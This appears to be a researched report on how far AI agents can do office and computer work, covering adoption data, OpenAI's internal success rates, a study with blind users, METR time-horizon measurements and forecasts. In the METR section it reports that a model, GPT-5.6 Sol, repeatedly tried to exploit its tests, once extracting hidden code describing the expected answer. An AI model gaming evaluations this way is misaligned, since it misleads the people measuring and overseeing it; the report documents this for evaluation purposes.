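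The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* gives several reasons for the decline. Some people didn't know the product existed, and others couldn't work out what to do with it. It also had problems with speed, reliability and security. Better publicity might have solved the first problem, but agents in 2025 were slow. The best agents are much faster now, so the failure of ChatGPT agent is weak evidence about demand for current agents.

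Anthropic followed in March 2026 with desktop control for the Mac, in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Users could also start jobs on their computer remotely. Security worries were an obvious obstacle to using it, and thezvi, in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, recommended allowing full control only on an isolated computer with nothing important on it.

On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that can work on a project for hours and produce finished spreadsheets, slides and documents. It can operate the user's computer in the background, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), but it can also use local files, a built-in browser and direct connections to other programs. PPC Land reported that OpenAI merged its separate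 Atlas browser into the new product. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to ChatGPT Work.

In the latest user count, on 21 July, OpenAI said that 10 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work or Codex. The Next Web (2026) points out that this is an unaudited company estimate and doesn't count paying customers or the number of agents they run. Ten million is about 1% of the more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut* mentions. The count also includes programmers who use Codex only to write code and never let it control the mouse.

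### The work people hand over

Anthropic has published a breakdown of what people do with Cowork, based on 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 across more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted each session into one of 20 categories. The largest was business processes and operations, with 33.4% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*. This category includes combining status updates into one report, writing checklists for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets, which is close to the accountant's month-end job. Writing and slides made up 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%.

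So people do use agents for ordinary desk work. But the breakdown doesn't show whether Claude finished the work correctly, how much the user had to fix, or whether Claude used the screen. Claude may, for example, read two spreadsheets and list the differences without clicking anything.

The same is true of Codex. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reported in June that about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users were knowledge workers, meaning people who work mainly with information, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. One of the users it describes, the mathematics professor Taiyo Inoue, has Codex write scripts that update assignments, calendars and announcements in his university's teaching software. He estimates that this saves him four to five hours a week. He no longer does this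 chore himself, although no agent has learned to click through the software as he did.

The United States has about 72 million knowledge workers. Even if the million who use Codex were all American, they would make up 1.4% of that total. The share who use any agent is higher, because other agents have users too.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, all employed or paid by OpenAI, analysed Codex use in more detail in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Users became more ambitious, but the share includes requests that Codex didn't complete. By June, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens of AI output a month as in November 2025, but token counts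 don't measure whether the extra text was useful.

### How many firms use AI, and for what?

Surveys of firms give higher figures because they count even minor uses of AI. In July 2026 the US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question. A shop whose owner writes adverts with a chatbot can count as much as an insurer that has agents process its claims forms. The figure also counts firms rather than workers, and most firms are small.

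In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A company can scale agents in one department without changing how the others work. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit remained at 37%.

Agents have spread furthest in software, but much of the extra activity there has yet to reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A team that writes code faster still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. If the same happens in offices, agents could fill in far more spreadsheets without companies finishing their accounts much sooner.

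### Inside OpenAI

The most detailed public figures on agents doing real work come from OpenAI's own research staff. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The table shows how much the results vary by type of work. Its figures come from OpenAI's report and two accounts of it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

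| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI produced these figures itself, and outsiders can't check them. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, dated 6 September, describes the method OpenAI used before revising it for November. An AI classifier read the records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If many of those were failures that nobody had noticed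 yet, the true success rates were lower than reported.

The percentages also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced in August. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what people delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers may have stopped assigning tasks they learned agents can't do, which would raise the rate, or they may have begun assigning harder ones, which would lower it.

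When agents must be more reliable, they can do only very short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes or less. That figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, from similar data, is about nine minutes.

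Yet OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

An agent that fails more than half the time is still useful if its failures are quick to spot. By the earlier condition for the accountant, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks is worth using if the attempt and the checking together take less than about 83 minutes of the researcher's time. A researcher who runs several agents at once can also do other work while they run. But people still have to catch the failures. In the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour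 tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and in November some researchers complained that agents produced "AI slop" that they had to review closely.

Few other workplaces resemble this one, because the work is mostly code and text, the users build the agents for a living, and their employer also sells the tokens. The $2,400 is seven and a half times what the accountant in the earlier examples costs for an eight-hour day.

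### Eight blind users

A study from September 2026 tested an agent on people's own everyday tasks. Blind people generally use a computer through a screen reader, which speaks the contents of a window or sends them to a braille display. Finding a button in an unfamiliar menu this way can be slow, so blind people may have more to gain from an agent than most office workers. But they can't glance at the screen to see what the agent has done.

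Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked with their screen readers on Windows. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Four human annotators judged each attempt from the records.

GPT-5 fully carried out 52.5% of the commands. It made some progress on another 34%, completing an average of about two thirds of the necessary steps before it failed. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which succeeded on 37.9% to 48.5% of them. The paper gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for GPT-5, but this treats the commands as independent when they came from only eight people. Results for another eight people could have been quite different.

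The agent was good at direct requests, such as changing a font or inserting a page break. It did worse when the option it needed was out of sight. For example, it could set Word's margins to "narrow" from the margins menu, but when a user wanted custom margins, which require opening another window, it reported that no such option existed. Failures to find hidden options made up 21.4% of its unsuccessful attempts. In another 24.6%, it tried to use controls that weren't there or clicked in the wrong place.

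It also made mistakes on simple requests. When asked for Arial in size 14, it sometimes changed the font but not the size. Once it created a new sheet in Excel, failed to detect that it had finished, and kept creating more. Another time it selected the option to save a document as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. A sighted user would probably notice the extra sheets at once, but a blind user might not find them until much later.

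GPT-5 was more than a year old by then, and newer agents would probably do considerably better. The 52.5% success rate also covers only the tasks that participants were still willing to delegate. Some never gave the agent sensitive work, such as banking or anything involving passwords. Others gave up on a whole type of task after a few failures. When the agent couldn't do advanced formatting in Word, for example, they didn't try similar jobs in OneNote.

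Several participants didn't want full automation. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." These participants wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar window, tell them what had just changed or help when they were stuck, and then let them carry on.

### Is slow adoption an excuse?

In their February 2026 interview, Patel and Amodei disagreed about what low use of AI means. Amodei thinks AI will spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but still with a delay. Patel called such talk of slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse people make when a model can't do something.

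Patel argued that if an AI could do the same work as a person, employers should find it easier to take on. A model can read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes, and every copy of it can share what the others know. Hiring a person is risky, but an employer who has tested one copy of a model can use more copies of it. Companies already go through the trouble of recruiting people, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year worldwide, because people are useful.

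Amodei's best evidence was the programming agent Claude Code. Big companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do, even though their developers can set it up as easily and have as much reason to. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers who know little about AI have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Both kinds of company get the same product, so its ability can't explain the delay.

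But a delay of some months doesn't explain why agents haven't taken over most office work, and Amodei didn't claim that it does. He said that AI had not reached the level of AGI and named computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment. Patel accepted that adoption might cause a slight slowdown. Their disagreement is about the length of the delay. Amodei thought that the largest revenues could come one or two years after powerful AI arrives, or at a stretch five. If he is right, agents could be able to do most desk tasks long before any survey shows it, whereas if Patel is right, low use is a fairly prompt sign that they can't. For Suleyman's prediction of full automation by August 2027 to come true, agents would have to be both capable enough and widely adopted by then.

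Patel's comparison leaves out some of what makes a person easy to hire. Companies already have contracts, references, payroll and disciplinary rules for employees, and somebody to hold responsible when a payment goes wrong, but they are still developing the equivalents for agents. A very capable agent could help set these up, but somebody would still have to tell it to, as Amodei noted about rewriting old software.

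The record so far gives some support to both Patel's view and Amodei's. The number of subscribers using ChatGPT agent fell from four million to at most one million in a few months, though no legal department was stopping them. The blind participants who stopped asking for advanced formatting had no approval process to go through either. In both cases people tried an agent and gave up, which fits Patel's view better than Amodei's. On the other hand, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use is nearly universal inside OpenAI and lower and more uneven outside it, as we would expect if adoption were slow. This isn't a clean comparison, because OpenAI's staff also have unusually suitable work, expert colleagues and no bill to pay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that even at OpenAI a few people ran many agents while most used them sparingly and hesitantly.

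AI companies could do a lot to settle whether adoption or the product itself is holding back the use of agents by publishing how many people who try an agent are still using it three months later, and for which tasks. If most people keep using it and the non-users are mainly people whose employers haven't approved it, the obstacle is adoption, but if most give up, the obstacle is the product. Tracking the use of a single, unchanged model for a year after its release would also help, because any growth would have to come from people learning about it, reorganising their work or getting permission.

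Freelance work is perhaps the fairest test of Patel's argument. People who need a logo or a data analysis already hire strangers online for single jobs, often without a legal department or a security review, and could try an agent the same afternoon. Agents still fail most such projects on the Remote Labor Index, so it is unsurprising that clients keep hiring people. Suppose agents could complete 80% of projects in one field, at a lower price and with little checking. Patel's view that a true substitute spreads quickly will look right if clients in that field stop hiring freelancers within a few months. If they are still hiring about as many two years later, people will have changed their habits more slowly than he expected.

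## What do the trends and the forecasters say about the next two years?

If recent trends continue, agents will do hour-long computer tasks with 80% success between September 2027 and April 2028. They would reach the same success rate on week-long tasks between mid-2029 and 2031. Some forecasters expect much faster progress because AI has begun to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Sceptics reply that the trends come from tidy tasks with automatic checks, which are a poor guide to ordinary office work.

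### How METR measures a time horizon

Many of these forecasts start from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the average time of those who succeed (the geometric mean) as the task's length. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length:

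chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β is roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish much sooner. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

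METR uses software tasks because they can be self-contained and a program can check the result. METR points out that most jobs aren't like that. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The professionals also started each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the project might need far less time.

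### Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter?

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(h/t) in the formula must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If β is 0.6, the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. GPT-5's figures fit this fairly well. *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the model's 80% horizon as 25 minutes (tdo, 2025).

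If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so an agent fails even some short ones.

On the same curve, a model succeeds 90% of the time on tasks about a thirteenth as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a two-hundredth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

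### The latest measurements

In early 2026, time horizons approached the limit of what METR's tests could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours.

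One reason for the warning is a shortage of long tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take.

Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. Sol made such attempts more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

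METR updated its chart on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four months. Over two years, it would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four. The choice of doubling time therefore affects a forecast more than almost anything else.

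### Time horizons for computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons on WebArena and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but lagged by about two years.

METR's OSWorld estimate was rough because it had only overall scores and assumed that success fell with task length as it does on software tasks. METR also had few other areas with such short horizons to compare, so it couldn't tell whether computer use would catch up or stall. To illustrate the gap, Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that a five-hour horizon on software tasks could shrink to three minutes on computer-use tasks.

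The same method gives a rough current horizon from OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes a person about 96 minutes. Claude Opus 5's two entries on the November leaderboard completed 31.4% and 44.3% of tasks. If every task had the median length and β were 0.6, those scores would imply 50% horizons of about 39 and 74 minutes. GPT-5.5's results offer a check on the method. Its 13% score in June implies a horizon of 11 minutes and about 29% success on half-hour tasks, which is reasonably close to the 24% it achieved on tasks that take a person under 45 minutes.

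Computer use may therefore have caught up somewhat with software. But agents on OSWorld 2.0 can do much of the work by writing code, so the benchmark doesn't purely measure how well they operate a screen.

### One extrapolation

If the 50% horizon for computer use were one hour on 1 December 2026, the number of doublings needed to reach a target would be log₂ of the required 50% horizon in hours. A 40-hour week would take 5.3 doublings, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add another 2.3.

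| Target | 50% horizon needed | Doublings | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task, 50% success | 1 hour | 0 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| One-hour task, 80% success | 5 hours | 2.3 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| Three-hour task, 90% success | 38 hours | 5.2 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| One-week task, 50% success | 40 hours | 5.3 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
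| One-week task, 80% success | 198 hours | 7.6 | June 2029 | May 2031 |

The three-hour task represents the accountant's month-end reconciliation. In the earlier example, where an undetected mistake cost $1,000, an agent had to succeed about 90% of the time before her employer could skip checking its work. Reaching that success rate on three-hour tasks takes almost as many doublings as reaching 50% on week-long tasks.

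Starting from 40 minutes instead of an hour would delay every date by two to four months. A change in the trend would move the dates much further. A week-long task in the table means a single connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, and a week spent on unrelated receipts isn't a week-long task either.

A horizon also applies only to the set of tasks it was measured on. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a forum essay, points out that horizons can differ between tasks by many orders of magnitude. AI can find a fact in texts that would take a person days to read, but in 2025 it still failed most OSWorld tasks, which took people about two minutes. So we should expect agents to fail some ten-minute office chores even after they can do the average one-week task.

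### The case for fast progress

The most prominent forecasters on this side are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Ajeya Cotra of METR also takes the possibility of very rapid progress seriously. Their argument is mainly about AI research. For desk work, the case has four premises.

Scores on OSWorld rose from 12% to above 80% in about two years, faster than many people expected. The best objection to relying on this trend is that OSWorld's tasks are short and companies had strong reasons to train for them. For example, MiniMax M3 beat people on OSWorld but did badly on OSWorld-Pro. But Claude Opus 5 did well on both, so the objection is weaker for the strongest models.

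The gains on OSWorld 2.0 are harder to dismiss because its tasks are long. The best completion rate roughly doubled between June and November, although corrections to the test may explain part of the rise. METR raises the broader concern that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. If so, any collection of benchmarks would overstate how fast AI is improving.

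Fast progress also seems likely because companies can produce training tasks cheaply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the company adjusts the model to favour whatever succeeded. A virtual computer with an imitation banking site and a script that checks the result is close to ideal for this, since thousands of copies can run at once and no real money moves. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, accepts that this training has sped up progress but expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once it takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. Growth in the software horizon shows no clear sign of slowing yet, though the horizon is now so long that it is hard to measure.

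The newest premise is that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the conclusions of four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single index, on which its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

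METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed in October 2026 came from using AI. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If a speed-up of that size also applied to computer use, a seven-month doubling time would fall to about four months.

The obvious weakness is that outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There are also problems with what remains:

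- Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR also thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.
- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, according to Naam. METR is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain it, but the evidence for that is among the redacted material.
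- OpenAI's models show much less acceleration. On its own version of Epoch's capabilities index they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Even Cotra said that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff, so their conclusion is still good evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up. It is weaker evidence about how much of the speedup was caused by AI.

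### The case for slow progress

Naam is the most detailed critic of the fast forecasts. In early 2026, Patel doubted that models could do whole jobs without learning as employees do. The Epoch employee who tried to automate his own work expected steady progress, but much later dates than the AI Futures Project gives.

One worry is that there are so many kinds of rare situations that one of them comes up most days. Self-driving cars are the standard example, and Musk chose them as his model for an AI that operates a computer. In METR's comparison, the horizon of Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double. At that rate, AI systems would not be able to do one-week computer tasks with 50% success until autumn 2035.

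But an office agent has advantages over a self-driving car. It can practise on copied software without hurting anyone, and it can usually stop and ask a person. METR also found that AI's abilities have grown much faster in computer use than in driving. These advantages are limited, because companies can build practice tasks only for situations they have thought of. The Epoch employee didn't expect an agent to fail at copying text out of Google Docs. He warns that people forecast dates that are too early when they assume a job is "just" one task, because new obstacles appear once AI can do that task.

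Much of what an accountant knows isn't written down, such as which supplier always invoices late or which manager wants a phone call first. Naam says an expert in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people whose times METR uses to measure task length. If a tenfold gap also held for office work, a task that takes a newcomer ten hours would take the accountant only one. The dates in the table would then be 13 to 23 months later if tasks were measured by how long they take the accountant.

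Patel himself gave a good reply, which is that a model can read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes. The Epoch employee also thought it shouldn't be very hard to give an AI his writing preferences and his institute's view of the world. That helps with anything people have recorded. An agent could ask about the rest, but somebody then has to notice what it is missing and answer its questions.

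If agents could learn on the job, they would pick up such knowledge as a new employee does. Amodei thought AI companies would probably solve on-the-job learning within a year or two, or could get most of the way without it. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the model. If nobody can demonstrate this by late 2027, Patel's objection will look stronger.

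The most serious obstacle may be work that can't be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a good strategy memo doesn't provide one. METR included some work of this kind in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's tests, said these results didn't surprise him.

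Yet a lot of desk work can be checked, at least in part, for example by seeing whether a reconciliation balances or a form went to the right department. For work that takes judgement, companies can pay professionals to list what a good answer needs. On APEX-Agents, which grades answers against such lists, the best score more than doubled in roughly seven months. AI systems will probably improve more slowly at work that depends on taste or on knowing a client, because a list captures less of it.

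Naam's own evidence comes from real work inside AI companies. He estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, and says projections from benchmarks are 33 times as long as that and 41 times as long as Google's 80% horizon. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario predicts.

By contrast, OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. With β at 0.6, that equals about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, the same as METR's recent trend. The rise from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks implies slightly faster growth. Changes in what researchers delegated may explain part of both increases.

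Naam could still be right about the 80% horizon. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, nearly nine times his 80% figure, whereas on METR's tasks the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. So on real work, agents seem to be improving quickly at long tasks while still failing too many short ones. An employer who needs reliable work would see slower progress than the headline trend suggests.

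### How good were earlier forecasts?

Forecasters have predicted both too much progress and too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in early 2025 that asked people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
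| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost exact |

Computer use improved faster than the median forecaster expected, although the repair of OSWorld in July 2025 may have raised scores by counting some correct work that was previously marked as a failure. In *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, 12 people together estimated 71.9% for the same question. That is very close to the actual result, but forecasters there can revise their answers as new results arrive.

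Cotra made one of the clearest underestimates. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% software horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th percentile 40 hours). Within two months METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

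*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions, including that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, scored 61.4%. This comparison slightly favors the scenario, because its prediction was for the original OSWorld and the model was tested on the repaired version. The scenario also predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025. The same model reached 82%, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post.

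AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Time horizons were also behind. In the discussion of GPT-5 that tdo started, a reader noted that the scenario's curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's, and doubted that any model would reach it that year. None did, but by Naam's figure Claude Mythos Preview reached it a few months later, in early 2026.

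### What do forecasters expect now?

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described big weaknesses in forecasting from time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. The three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. At the time, Kokotajlo gave even odds to a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

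Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts because of METR's report on Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. A shift of three years in three months may be a sensible response to important evidence, but it also shows how much their forecast depends on a report that is missing most of its evidence.

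| Forecaster and date | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace all of an AI company's human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| The same group, November 2026 | Be able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Replace all of an AI company's human researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI's employee, February 2026 | Rebuild a complex interactive website | 50% by late 2027 |
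| The same employee, February 2026 | Copy an article from Google Docs to two publishing sites | 50% by mid-2028 |
| The same employee, February 2026 | Write a publishable article, after two rounds of comments | 50% by late 2028 or early 2029 |

Copying an article is a single chore, which an AI that can automate all white-collar work could also do. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks such an AI could well arrive before the Epoch employee expects even odds of AI being able to copy an article. He made his forecasts nine months earlier, so he might now choose earlier dates, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

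The rest comes from what each expects to happen after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to quickly build better AI, including AI that can do every other kind of office work. On that view, the slow doubling of computer-use horizons hardly matters after 2027. But automated researchers might need examples of how real offices work, and time to find out what goes wrong there. For example, they could design a better agent in a week but have to wait until the end of the month to see whether it got the accounts right.
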